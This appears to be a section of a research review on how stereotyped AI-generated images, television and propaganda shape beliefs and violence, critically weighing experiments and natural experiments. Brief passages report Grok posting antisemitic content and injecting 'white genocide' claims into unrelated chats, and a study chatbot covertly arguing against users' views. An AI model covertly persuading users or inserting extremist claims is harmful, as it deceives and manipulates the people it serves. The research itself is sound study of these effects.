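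Compared with people who had seen nothing, those who saw uniform sets gave higher estimates on all four questions except the one about White people. Those who saw mixed sets gave lower estimates on all four. Whether the researchers attributed the pictures to an AI system or to an artist made no significant difference.

AlDahoul and colleagues describe higher estimates as more biased, but they compared the answers with other people's guesses, not with the true percentages. In the mixed sets for the first question, only one person in six was White, far below the White share of the American population. Anyone who used such a set to judge who works as a chef could have ended up further from the truth. The experiments are good evidence that seeing six pictures can change people's estimates, but not that mixed pictures make those estimates more accurate.

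In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed participants six faces on each of 100 trials, one man and one woman from each of three groups (White, Asian and Black). Participants chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw pictures of financial managers from Stable Diffusion, three at a time for a second and a half, about as long as people look at a picture on their phones. White men made up 85 per cent of the pictures the model produced. Afterwards, participants repeated the first task.

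Participants chose White men 32.4 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2 per cent afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the figure fell slightly, from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent. The two changes differ by about 7 percentage points (*d* = 0.46; confidence interval 1 to 13 points). Glickman and Sharot replicated the finding in a second experiment but did not test how long the effect lasts.

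*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on ordinary image search that included a follow-up. In the experiment, 423 Americans used Google to look up occupations. One group searched for images and another for text in news stories, while a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men, on a scale from −1 (women) to 1 (men). The average association was 0.06 stronger in the image group than in either of the other groups. The difference was much larger for some occupations. For example, the text group rated the job of model −0.32, and the image group rated it −0.62.

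Participants also took an implicit test of whether they associated men with science and women with the liberal arts. The image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group immediately afterward and still scored significantly higher three days later. But its immediate score was not significantly higher than the text group's. Guilbeault and colleagues call the implicit results only suggestive, partly because these scores were less stable than the explicit ratings in similar studies they ran.

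*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025), by three of the same researchers, found that online pictures show women as younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age gap between men and women in the workforce. In an experiment with 459 people, searching for images of occupations strengthened this bias in participants' beliefs and hiring preferences. According to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, people in the image group had to label the gender of the person in each picture and estimate their age. They therefore paid much closer attention to both than someone idly scrolling would.

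### Advice on the screen

The largest effects come from experiments in which an AI system recommends an answer. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four such experiments with 782 people. Participants looked at the faces of young White strangers and picked the traits that best fitted their first impression of each. Working alone in the first round, they already tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and stereotypically female traits for women. In the second round, they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system trained to read faces. The researchers had fixed these recommendations in advance, so that some people received stereotyped advice and others the opposite.

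Stereotyped advice made participants' choices more stereotyped, and the opposite advice reversed their original bias. In the second experiment, the two groups differed by 2.59 standard deviations, about nine times the largest effect that Sim and colleagues found.

Allan and colleagues conclude that stereotyped advice spreads more easily than advice that challenges stereotypes. In the second experiment, participants' bias reached 46 per cent of the bias in the stereotyped advice but only 29 per cent of the bias in the opposite advice. Some of this gap comes from the calculation, because participants leaned towards stereotypes before receiving any advice, which raised the first figure and lowered the second. If that lean equalled about 8.5 per cent of the bias in the advice, equally persuasive advice in both directions would have produced these percentages. How often participants followed the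 advice is better evidence. They were less willing to accept stereotypically female traits than stereotypically male ones for men's faces, but the direction of the advice made no difference for women's faces.

In the last two experiments, the advice was a short description written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. These descriptions were better than lists of traits at persuading people to go against a stereotype, but no better at reinforcing one. Neutral descriptions removed participants' bias in one experiment but not in the other, where the model's wording was less constrained.

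In all four experiments, the advice stayed on the screen until the participant answered. People may have clicked on the highlighted traits because it was easy or because they trusted the machine, and no experiment ended with a round without advice to test whether their impressions had changed. The results are therefore strong evidence that AI advice can steer a judgement while someone is using it, but weak evidence that it changes attitudes.

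Glickman and Sharot avoided this problem in a different task. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw the AI's answer only after giving their own. The AI was biased towards "sad", and participants became more biased in that direction over time, answering "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before working with the AI and 56.3 per cent while working with it. People who thought the AI was another person picked up less of its bias. So a label can matter when people are learning from a system's judgements, though it didn't matter for AlDahoul's pictures.

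Someone who needs a picture for a slide or an advertisement will usually pick from the few that a generator offers. Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025), in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, studied this choice in five experiments with 2,994 American adults. The more stereotyped pictures a set contained, the more likely people were to choose one. This was partly because even a random pick from such a set is more likely to be stereotyped, but people's existing biases also contributed. Making people aware of the stereotypes led them to avoid those they saw as harmful, but not those they saw as harmless. Someone making a slide may see a picture of a male doctor as harmless and show it to an audience that had no part in choosing it.

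### Why the results differ

The experiments that asked people to estimate or guess who does a job mostly found an effect, while those that measured attitudes mostly did not. This makes sense, because people who don't know how many tailors are men may reasonably treat six pictures of tailors as a clue, but three pictures of women without ovens give them no reason to think women less competent. Wang and colleagues also asked participants to estimate who uses ovens more and who more often keeps house, and found no change in those answers either. However, their page showed whether each picture really contained an oven, so participants could see that the software was wrong.

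Pictures can also shift judgements in the opposite direction. In the hiring simulation by Alvero and colleagues, participants judged real candidates less favourably after seeing AI-generated faces, apparently because the candidates compared poorly with them. Raters had given the generated faces an average of 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness and the real ones 2.99. Lightly retouched photographs had no clear effect on how participants judged the candidates they saw next.

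Familiarity probably matters as well. Adults have met the stereotypes linking women with ovens and men with genius all their lives, whereas the psychologists Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio used obscure jobs such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Wang and colleagues note that this approach does find a change in belief, but that it creates new stereotypes, while their own pages activated existing ones. They attribute their null result to effects that are probably too diffuse and long-term for one survey to detect. Sim and colleagues argue that a few more stereotyped pictures may add little to an association that is already strong. Their test had room for higher scores, since the average was about 0.2 on a scale from −2 to 2. If Sim and colleagues are right, the limit is how little people still have to learn from one more picture of a male physicist. Generators mostly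 repeat old stereotypes, so the null results are probably the better guide to how a single session with a generator affects attitudes.

The choice of control group can change a study's practical implications. A company deciding whether to adjust its image generator needs to know how the effects of stereotyped pictures compare with those of the pictures that would replace them. In the first study by Sim and colleagues, people who saw equal numbers of women and men had slightly higher implicit bias than people who saw only stereotyped pictures, though the difference could be due to chance. By that measure, switching to an even split would not have reduced implicit bias. In AlDahoul's experiments, uniform sets usually raised estimates and mixed sets lowered them, so the same switch would have had a larger effect than a comparison with no pictures suggests.

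None of the experiments was large enough to detect very small effects. Sim and colleagues planned theirs to detect a *d* of 0.3, and AlDahoul and colleagues planned for 0.5. Detecting a *d* of 0.05 would take about 6,300 people in each group. An effect that small could still matter if it reached hundreds of millions of users and lasted. Small experiments can also overestimate the effects they do find, because a more accurate estimate might have been too small to reach statistical significance. The 7-point effect that Glickman and Sharot found could well be 2 or 3 points in reality.

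Participants may also guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. AlDahoul's participants identified the race of six people in a row and then estimated what percentage of chefs are White. Glickman and Sharot told theirs that they would see AI-generated pictures of financial managers, then asked them again who looked like a financial manager. The purpose was harder to guess in the two experiments that found no effect from stereotyped pictures. Sim and colleagues said they were testing an image generator, and Wang and colleagues asked people to imagine looking for a photo on their phone. Demand effects could therefore explain part of the contrast between estimates and attitudes. Nobody has yet measured how much by asking the same questions with and without a good cover story.

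Implicit tests are harder to fake, but their scores are difficult to translate into harm. Sim and colleagues cite research in which people with higher scores behave in more biased ways, but lowering someone's score may not improve their behaviour. A 2019 meta-analysis by Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies of attempts to change implicit scores. The attempts usually had small effects on the scores and trivial effects on behaviour, and the changes in scores did not explain the changes in behaviour. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025), a paper on using AI to counter stereotypes, also notes doubts about whether techniques for reducing implicit bias work. Even if pictures of female physicists lower implicit bias, this would be poor evidence that they lead anyone to treat women better. For the same reason, it is only modestly reassuring that stereotyped pictures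 did not raise it.

### When distress may express prejudice

In a 300-person study by Wang and colleagues, women rated errors that reinforced stereotypes 0.25 points worse than errors that violated them, while men rated the violations 0.34 points worse. The men's reaction came from errors about things people wear. They rated the two kinds of error about the same for other objects, such as trucks and wine glasses. Men were more upset when software wrongly detected lipstick or a skirt on a man than when it made the same mistake about a woman. Women reacted this way too, though less strongly.

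Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Some men may feel that their manhood is always in doubt and so see any hint of femininity as a threat. Others may be hostile to transgender people and dislike seeing a man with anything feminine. Either way, a company that tried to minimise reported distress would cater to prejudice.

They had argued that researchers should believe people who say that something harms them, and they admit that they must qualify this claim because of the result. They argue that if the men's distress does come from threatened masculinity or transphobia, designers should give it less weight. They appeal to standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a subordinated group are often better placed than others to recognise how it is mistreated. On this view, researchers need to understand who is upset and why before they count the distress.

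The principle is sound. Most people would agree that a racist's disgust at a picture of a mixed-race couple is no reason to stop showing such pictures. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar argument about public policy in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished people's preferences about what they get themselves from their preferences about what others get, and thought that counting the second kind could let prejudice decide the outcome.

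But the principle is hard to apply to these men, because the study didn't measure how they felt about their own masculinity or about transgender people. The analysis was exploratory, and its category of wearable items also included football helmets, which violate a stereotype when the software labels a woman as wearing one. Some men may have had a reason to be distressed that deserves full weight. A man who was bullied at school for seeming feminine might dread what friends would say if his phone labelled him as wearing lipstick. His distress would be about how other people treat him, as a woman's distress about the oven may be.

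The weight given to men's ratings relative to women's can decide which error a company fixes first. If both count equally, the errors that violate stereotypes come out slightly worse overall. If men's ratings count for less than about three quarters of women's, the errors that reinforce stereotypes come out worse. A survey of distress cannot determine how much men's ratings should count, and applying one discount to all men would reduce the weight given to men who have been bullied as well as to bigots. Researchers could do better by measuring prejudice in the same survey and discounting only the distress associated with it.

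## Long-term effects of stereotypes in mass media

Experiments with AI-generated images last minutes, but people see stereotypes in the media throughout their lives. Generative AI is too new for anyone to have followed its users for decades, so the best evidence about long-term exposure comes from television.

### Cultivation theory

In the 1970s the American communication researcher George Gerbner began studying heavy television viewers. His cultivation theory holds that they gradually come to see the world as television shows it. Gerbner was more interested in the patterns that thousands of programmes repeat than in the effect of a single violent programme on a child's behaviour. His team counted what appeared on the screen, much as auditors now count AI-generated faces, and then checked whether heavy viewers' beliefs matched it.

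Early studies of crime found that frequent viewers overestimated how common violent crime was and how likely they were to become victims, and that they trusted other people less, according to Sestir in *The Journal of Social Media in Society*. Researchers later extended the method to sex roles, minorities and occupations, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research*.

In 2021 Erik Hermann, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan published a meta-analysis of five decades of this work, covering 3,842 effects from 406 separate samples. The average correlation between watching television and holding beliefs that resemble its content was *r* = 0.107. It changed little over the decades, although the technology and business of television changed enormously. Their 2023 meta-analysis, *Cultivation and social media*, combined 460 effects from 66 samples and found an average correlation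 of 0.123, with higher figures for younger people.

A correlation of 0.107 means that differences in viewing account for about 1 per cent of the variation in beliefs. It corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.2 between two groups of equal size. If researchers split people in half by how much they watched, and again by how closely their beliefs matched television, about 53 per cent of the heavier viewers would be in the more television-like half, compared with 47 per cent of the lighter viewers. The average covers many topics besides stereotypes, so it is only a rough guide to the effects of stereotyped portrayals.

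Television might not have caused even this small difference. Frightened people may stay home and watch more. Poor people may watch more because other entertainment costs money, and they may also live where crime is more common, in which case their fear is reasonable. Researchers can adjust for income and age, but not for things they haven't measured.

In the 2021 meta-analysis, total viewing time correlated with beliefs more strongly than time spent on particular genres did, which fits both explanations. Gerbner would have expected this because he thought that most television told similar stories. But total viewing time may also be more closely related to a person's health, work and income than time spent on a genre such as crime drama is. On social media, by contrast, correlations were stronger for specific content than for general use.

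The correlation could also underestimate television's effect, because light viewers still watch some television and talk to people who watch more. If television had given everyone the same stereotype, a comparison of heavy and light viewers would show no effect.

### Effects on the people portrayed

Stereotypes might also harm the people they describe by making them perform worse. In 1995 Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson proposed that people who fear confirming a bad stereotype about their group do worse on difficult tests, an effect they called stereotype threat. The worry takes up attention that the test requires. Steele later argued that people who experience this repeatedly may lose interest in the subject.

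Appel and Weber (2017), in *Do mass mediated stereotypes harm members of negatively stereotyped groups?*, analyzed 33 experiments on stereotypes in advertisements, news stories and entertainment. Most of the participants were women. Members of a stereotyped group who saw stereotyped material did worse than members who saw something else, with an average *d* of −0.38. The effect was −0.26 for test performance and −0.53 for interest in the stereotyped field, such as a computer science career. People outside the group did slightly better after seeing the stereotypes (0.17), but that could be due to chance.

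Most of the experiments were small. In one from 2002, by Paul Davies and colleagues, 34 women watched television commercials and then took a maths test. The women whose commercials included gender stereotypes did much worse (*d* = −0.91). Appel and Weber found signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing from the literature, and a standard correction moved the average effect to between −0.36 and −0.19. Even that may be too large, since the five experiments (out of 33) that tested more than 100 members of the stereotyped group average about −0.13.

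Larger reviews of stereotype threat from any source, not only the media, give the theory less support. Oren Shewach, Paul Sackett and Sander Quint combined 212 experiments with more than 10,000 adults. *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat* (Dolan, 2019) reports that the effect was considerably smaller in studies that resembled real high-stakes exams. *A Multiverse Meta-Analysis of Stereotype Threat for Women* (Schreier, 2025) combined 92 studies of women in science and mathematics and found a *d* of −0.18, which Schreier judged trivial once she allowed for missing results. Early studies had found larger effects than recent ones.

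The most direct challenge came from eight laboratories that repeated a well-known experiment from 2005. In the original experiment, which tested 45 women, those told that a maths test measured differences between the sexes did far worse than the others (*d* = −0.82). *Registered Replication Report* (Stoevenbelt et al., 2026) found a difference of −0.006 among 822 women. A commercial is a less direct threat than the test's own instructions, so this result makes it harder to believe that commercials lower maths scores by nearly a standard deviation.

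Murphy, a psychologist who has worked on stereotype threat for more than 20 years, defends the theory in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*. Murphy argues that critics confuse the experience of threat with one of its possible results, lower test scores. Nearly everyone sometimes worries about being judged by a stereotype, but the worry should lower scores only if the test is very hard and matters to the person taking it. Murphy adds that stereotypes about women and maths have weakened, and cites a forthcoming meta-analysis in which the effects of racial stereotypes persist.

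The point about important tests is hard to reconcile with Shewach and colleagues' finding that the effect is smaller in conditions like those of real exams. The evidence on race is less settled. Alston, Darity and colleagues found no effect on students at a historically Black university. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA005* is much larger, with a planned sample of about 2,700 Black students. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who also built his reputation partly on this research, complains that a theory about gaps in test scores has become one about how people feel. Those feelings would still matter for representational harm, because a woman who spends an exam worrying about a stereotype has suffered experiential harm even if she gets the same mark.

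The replications also leave open whether media stereotypes put people off certain careers, the larger of Appel and Weber's two effects. But the evidence for this effect is weak. The largest of the experiments on careers, with 109 women, found that newspaper articles about entrepreneurs had practically no effect on the women's intention to start a business (*d* = 0.02).

### Exposure to hate

Hateful material might have clearer effects than stereotypes. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) is a review of 55 studies for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that produces systematic reviews of social research. The studies covered attacks on groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or gender, so they are more relevant to Grok's antisemitic posts than to pictures of male doctors.

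| Outcome | Evidence | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes to the group | Experiments | 0.41 | 0.005 to 0.82 | 8 |
| Negative stereotypes of the group | Experiments | 0.28 | −0.02 to 0.59 | 9 |
| Trust between groups | Experiments | −0.31 | −0.56 to −0.06 | 2 |
| Symptoms of depression | Experiments | 1.11 | 0.80 to 1.42 | 2 |
| Satisfaction with life | Correlations | −0.19 | −0.28 to −0.09 | 3 |
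| Violent behaviour | Correlations | 0.47 | 0.33 to 0.61 | 2 |
| Hate crime | Comparisons of areas | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.06 | 2 |

The effect on attitudes has the broadest support, but results from the eight experiments varied so much that Madriaza and colleagues would expect the true effect in a new study to fall anywhere between −1.05 and 1.88. Hateful material could therefore make attitudes much worse in one setting and better in another. Only eight of the 22 randomised experiments in the whole review had a clear description of how people were assigned to groups.

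The figure for depression is the largest in the table but one of the least reliable, because it comes from only two studies, one of 210 Black Americans and the other a thesis with 69 men. A questionnaire that people fill in shortly after reading abuse also probably measures low mood more than lasting illness. The correlation with violent behaviour comes from only two studies too, and violent people may be more likely to seek out hateful material.

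Some of the individual results listed in the review are hard to believe. In one study from Kuwait, exposure to hate apparently reduced support for free expression by 5.5 standard deviations. The average height difference between men and women is only about 2 standard deviations, so there is probably an error in the original data or in the conversion to a common scale.

The review found no clear link between online hate and hate crime, but two studies comparing places are too few to rule one out. Natural experiments with particular films, broadcasts and posts test the link more directly. Madriaza and colleagues nevertheless conclude that exposure to hate has a significant negative impact. The evidence supports that conclusion for attitudes but is much weaker for depression and violence.

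### Whether small effects add up

Gerbner's team answered the complaint that cultivation effects are small by pointing out that a drop of a few degrees in average temperature can cause an ice age. This is a good argument that small effects can matter across a large population, but it doesn't show that the effect on each person keeps growing.

Stereotypes in mass media may have long-term effects. Children see them in cartoons and advertisements before they know any engineers or doctors, so they have little experience to compare them with. They may then notice the people who fit a stereotype and forget those who don't. They also pass the stereotypes on to friends who never saw the cartoons or advertisements.

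Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot's influence builds up. They built an assistant that 3,160 American voters used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

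The hidden arguments were rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of participants in that group never saw a mention, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect was growing. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

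Before the main experiment, the researchers also paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which spoke favourably of it to half of them and gave the rest a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the effect faded at a constant rate, it shrank by about 16 per cent each week.

That rate can be used to illustrate how much fading matters. Suppose that each week's stereotyped pictures shift a belief by 0.01 standard deviations.

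| Time | Total shift if nothing fades | Total shift if 16% fades each week |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 1 year | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 5.20 | 0.06 |

The final figure in the middle column can't be right, because no amount of television separates viewers by five standard deviations. In the right-hand column, the belief stops changing within a few months because each week's pictures only replace the effect that has faded. This result depends on the whole effect fading eventually. If a tenth of each week's shift were permanent, the permanent part alone would add up to about 0.5 standard deviations in ten years. A follow-up after three weeks can't detect a lasting effect that small, and changes in opinions about social media may fade faster than changes in stereotypes.

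Glickman and Sharot found a *d* of 0.46 after a brief exposure to generated pictures of financial managers, while years of heavier television viewing are associated with a difference of only about 0.2. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things and light viewers also see plenty of stereotypes. Still, it suggests that most of the immediate effect either fades or reaches a limit.

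Stereotyped pictures probably have a limited effect on people who already know the stereotype, as Sim and colleagues argued about men and genius. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but conversations designed to strengthen those views had no detectable effect. Stereotyped pictures mostly repeat what people have already heard, so their effect may be closer to that of the conversations designed to strengthen views.

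Stereotyped pictures could still do harm by maintaining a stereotype that would otherwise fade, even if they don't strengthen it. In that case, an experiment that added a few more pictures would show no effect, although removing such pictures for a year might weaken the belief. Testing this would require replacing a large share of the stereotyped material that people see, and generated pictures are only part of that material.

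### Chatbots compared with television

People may encounter stereotypes more often than participants in the basic income experiment encountered persuasion. A chatbot can argue about welfare policy only when the conversation allows it, but a story or picture about almost anything can include a person. Participants also rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it. A male doctor in a picture they had asked for would give them less reason to be suspicious. The experiment is therefore good evidence that occasional nudges don't build up over two months, but weak evidence about stereotypes that people see every day for years.

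Conversation can be far more persuasive than broadcasting. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems beat professional canvassers and champion debaters, mainly because they could supply more information more quickly. Both studies tested deliberate persuasion, so their results may not apply to unintended stereotyping, such as an image model repeatedly drawing doctors as men.

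People may also resist a chatbot less than they would resist another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it, and they were persuaded more. This could help explain why Glickman and Sharot's participants picked up less of an AI's bias when they thought it was a person.

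Personalisation seems to add less to persuasion than many people fear. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) found that messages tailored to readers, or that readers could discuss, were not much more persuasive than one generic message. Personalisation could even reduce stereotyping. A chatbot with data showing that its user is a female surgeon might stop defaulting to male surgeons, though it might also learn to give bigoted users the stereotypes they want.

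The privacy of AI use also has mixed effects. A family watching television together could laugh at a stereotype or object to it, while someone alone with a chatbot hears no other opinion. But Jeremy Waldron's main concern about posters was that people could use them to tell a minority publicly that it is unwelcome, and a picture kept private can't be used that way.

In Gerbner's day, three networks dominated American television, and he thought their programmes had much in common. A few companies now supply most chatbots, and a change by one of them can reach millions of people at once. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company can correct stereotypes in its chatbot's default output just as quickly, whereas changing television meant persuading thousands of writers and producers. Velez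 and colleagues point out that outsiders can detect covert persuasion by regularly giving chatbots the same prompts and comparing the answers. The same method would reveal a change in stereotypes.

Sim and colleagues found that people who used image generators frequently tended to hold more sexist views, and theirs is the closest study to cultivation research on generative AI. The correlations were slightly higher than the average in television studies, but they came from one sample and, as with television, leave it unclear whether use causes the views.

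## Natural experiments on media and violence

The ideal way to learn whether a portrayal causes hostility or merely appeals to hostile people would be to show it in randomly chosen towns and keep it out of others. Nobody would run that experiment with serious propaganda, but accidents in how propaganda is distributed sometimes come close to it.

Suppose a film reaches one county in March and a similar county in September, and violence rises in each just after the film arrives. A national trend can't easily explain both rises. But the researcher still has to show that the timing was unrelated to how hostile people in each county already were.

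### *The Birth of a Nation* on tour

D. W. Griffith's silent film *The Birth of a Nation* (1915) portrays Black men as predators and the Ku Klux Klan as heroes. In one scene a white woman jumps off a cliff to escape a Black man who wants to marry her, and the Klan then lynches him. About 10 million Americans saw the film in its first two years. Fewer than 60 per cent of counties had a cinema or theatre, and many of these venues couldn't hold the projectors and orchestra the film needed, so companies toured the country with it for nearly five years.

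Ang (2023) studied the tour of *The Birth of a Nation*, using newspaper advertisements and a trade magazine to date the film's first showing in 621 counties. He then compared each county's record of lynchings and race riots before and after that date with those of other counties in the same state in the same weeks. This controls for lasting differences between counties and for anything that affected a whole state at once.

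In the month after the film arrived, the weekly chance of a lynching rose by 0.0011, compared with an average of 0.0003 across all counties. Ang calls this a fourfold increase. Harvard Kennedy School, describing an earlier version of the study, said a lynching or riot was five times as likely as normal. The two figures are compatible, because an increase of about four times the average brings the total to nearly five times the average.

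These multiples are based on very few events. The increase comes to three or four extra lynchings and about one extra riot across 621 counties in the five weeks that Ang counts as a month. The same counties had two lynchings in the six months before the film arrived, and 15 of them had a lynching or riot in the year after. But at the average rate for all American counties between 1913 and 1922, 621 counties would have had about 13 such events in a year without the film. The low number before the film may therefore have been partly chance, and the evidence that the film caused violence depends on how soon the violence followed it.

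Neither result is statistically significant by the usual test. If the film had no effect, chance would produce a rise in lynchings this large about 6 per cent of the time and a rise in riots this large about 30 per cent of the time. Ang also reassigned the arrival dates at random 500 times. Two of the 500 random schedules produced a larger rise in lynchings than the real one, and 37 produced a larger rise in riots.

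Two other checks support Ang's finding. States where more people could see the film had more killings of minorities over the next decade, but not more killings of white people. Violence also did not follow screenings of *Mickey*, a 1918 comedy about an orphan that sold over 40 million tickets, against an estimated 15 million for Griffith's film. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that the film set off some killings, but it can't show whether the true multiple was two or eight.

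### Old theatres and the Klan

The original Ku Klux Klan had collapsed in the 1870s. William Simmons, a preacher, founded a new one in November 1915, timed it to the Atlanta opening of *The Birth of a Nation*, and placed recruiting advertisements beside the showtimes. His Klan took its burning crosses and its uniform of white robes from the film. These details are good evidence that the film influenced the new Klan, even without statistics.

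Measuring the film's effect on local Klan chapters is harder because distributors favoured rich towns with fine theatres, which may have been more or less receptive to the Klan than other places. Ang therefore used whether a county already had a theatre in 1914 as an instrumental variable. Such a variable changes the chance of seeing the film but should have no other connection with Klan chapters.

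Suppose, with invented numbers, that having an old theatre made a county 20 percentage points more likely to show the film and 13 points more likely to have a Klan chapter later. If theatres affected the Klan only through the film, the film must account for all 13 points. Dividing 13 by 20 then implies that showing the film made a chapter 65 points more likely in counties that showed it because they had a theatre. The division also magnifies errors, so if counties with old theatres were 2 points more likely to form a chapter for some other reason, the estimate would be 10 points too high.

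| Outcome | Counties that showed the film | Other counties | Ang's estimate of the film's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klan chapter by 1930 | 56% | 25% | +66 points |
| Hate group between 2000 and 2019 | 60% | 32% | +37 points |

Both estimates are larger than the simple difference between the two kinds of county. Ang argues that this difference is too small because the archives miss some showings and because the film went to wealthier places where the Klan recruited less. He estimates that the film brought more than a million men into the Klan.

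Kansas provides a test, because its governor banned the film until the mid-1920s. If theatres attracted the Klan for some other reason, they should have done so in Kansas too, but Ang found no sign of it. Theatres that opened after the tour didn't predict Klan chapters either. But Kansas also had 50 to 100 per cent more Klan members per capita than neighbouring Nebraska and Missouri, so the Klan could evidently thrive where the film was banned.

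The claims about the present day need the most caution. Ang estimates that showing the film added 1.2 hate crimes a year per 100,000 residents between 2000 and 2018, an increase of 85 per cent over the average. A county with a large theatre in 1914 may differ from its neighbours today in many ways, including how carefully its police record hate crimes. But better record-keeping should also have raised the number of recorded hate crimes against white people, and Ang found no such increase. He attributes nearly all the lasting effect to the Klan chapters, some of which outlived the organisation. If he is right, the harm persisted through an institution long after most people had stopped watching the film.

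### Kaestner's critique

The economist Robert Kaestner rejects all three sets of results. In *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"* (2023), he argues that historians had already explained the Klan's rapid growth from 1919 to 1924 and its collapse from 1925 to 1927, and he calls Ang's analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed". Econ Journal Watch (2023), which published the critique, offered Ang space to reply in a later issue because Kaestner had finished too late for it to ask for a reply in the same one.

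The dates support Kaestner's case about the Klan. Ang's own data contain only five chapters before the end of 1919, when the tour was over, and more than a thousand by 1925. The boom followed the creation of a professional recruiting department in June 1920. Recruiters may well have found it easier to sign up men who had cheered the Klan on screen, so both explanations can be true. But a county-level estimate of 66 points implies that the other causes historians have credited explain little.

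*Reconciliation Narratives* (Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues, 2023) used the same film to study how white Americans from the North and South made peace after the Civil War. Its instrument was different: showings of an earlier adventure serial, *The Million Dollar Mystery*. The film encouraged white people to unite against a common enemy, and some apparently did. Where it played, local newspapers became more patriotic and less divisive, more men joined the navy, and parents gave babies more names associated with the other side in the war. Discrimination against Black workers also increased.

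This supports the view that the film changed people's behaviour, though it doesn't test the effect on lynchings. The two teams also shared data while revising their papers, so the papers are not wholly independent. Esposito and colleagues add that a portrayal can make its audience friendlier to one another and more hostile to the people portrayed, so surveying only the audience would have made the film look beneficial.

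### Hate radio in Rwanda

Before and during the 1994 genocide, the Rwandan station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used records of people prosecuted for the killings to compare villages that could receive the station with villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributes roughly 10 per cent of the violence, or about 51,000 perpetrators, to the broadcasts.

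Reception also increased militia violence in neighbouring villages that couldn't hear the broadcasts. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. Such spillovers contaminate the comparison group in any natural experiment. Here, a study that only compared violence in villages with and without a signal would miss part of the harm.

Critics have questioned what the signal measures. A village within range may have had few radios, or listeners who preferred another station. The hills that block a signal may also make a village harder for militias to reach. Statistical controls can account for the hills more easily than for listening habits, because the latter requires knowing how Rwandans used radio.

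Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* describes a different objection from the political scientist Scott Straus, who thinks the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Yanagizawa-Drott's method can't disprove this, as the post notes, because every village in the study was in a country where the genocide was under way. The estimate may be right for Rwanda in 1994 without showing what the same broadcasts would have done in a peaceful country. It also implies that about 90 per cent of the violence would have happened without the station.

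### "Chinese virus"

Donald Trump first called the coronavirus the "Chinese Virus" on Twitter on 16 March 2020. He repeated it the next day, and used it in four tweets on 18 March and at a press conference on 19 March. Cao, Lindo and Zhong (2022), in *Can Social Media Rhetoric Incite Hate Incidents?*, counted daily anti-Asian incidents that people had reported to Stop AAPI Hate, a monitoring group. The number of incidents on 20 March was 125 per cent higher than the day before. It stayed high for another day and then fell back.

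The rise was much greater in counties that had voted for Trump in 2016. Cao and colleagues estimated the difference at over 4,000 per cent, or about 59 extra incidents per 100,000 Asian residents. The percentage is so large mainly because the starting rate was close to zero. Many of these counties also have few Asian residents, so a single report can change the rate sharply. In a county with 1,000 Asian residents, one report equals a rate of 100 per 100,000.

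Most of the incidents were also far less severe than those in the studies of Griffith's film and RTLM. Verbal abuse made up 54 per cent of them, shunning 18 per cent, and physical assault, which included coughing and spitting, 12 per cent. Cao and colleagues found little evidence that assaults rose more in Trump's counties.

The biggest weakness is that Stop AAPI Hate began collecting reports on 19 March, one day before the spike. People may have been more willing to report recent incidents. Cao and colleagues reply that many reports described earlier incidents, that the busiest day for filing reports was 23 March, and that greater awareness should have raised reporting more in liberal counties. These answers are reasonable, but data collection that had begun months earlier would have been far more convincing.

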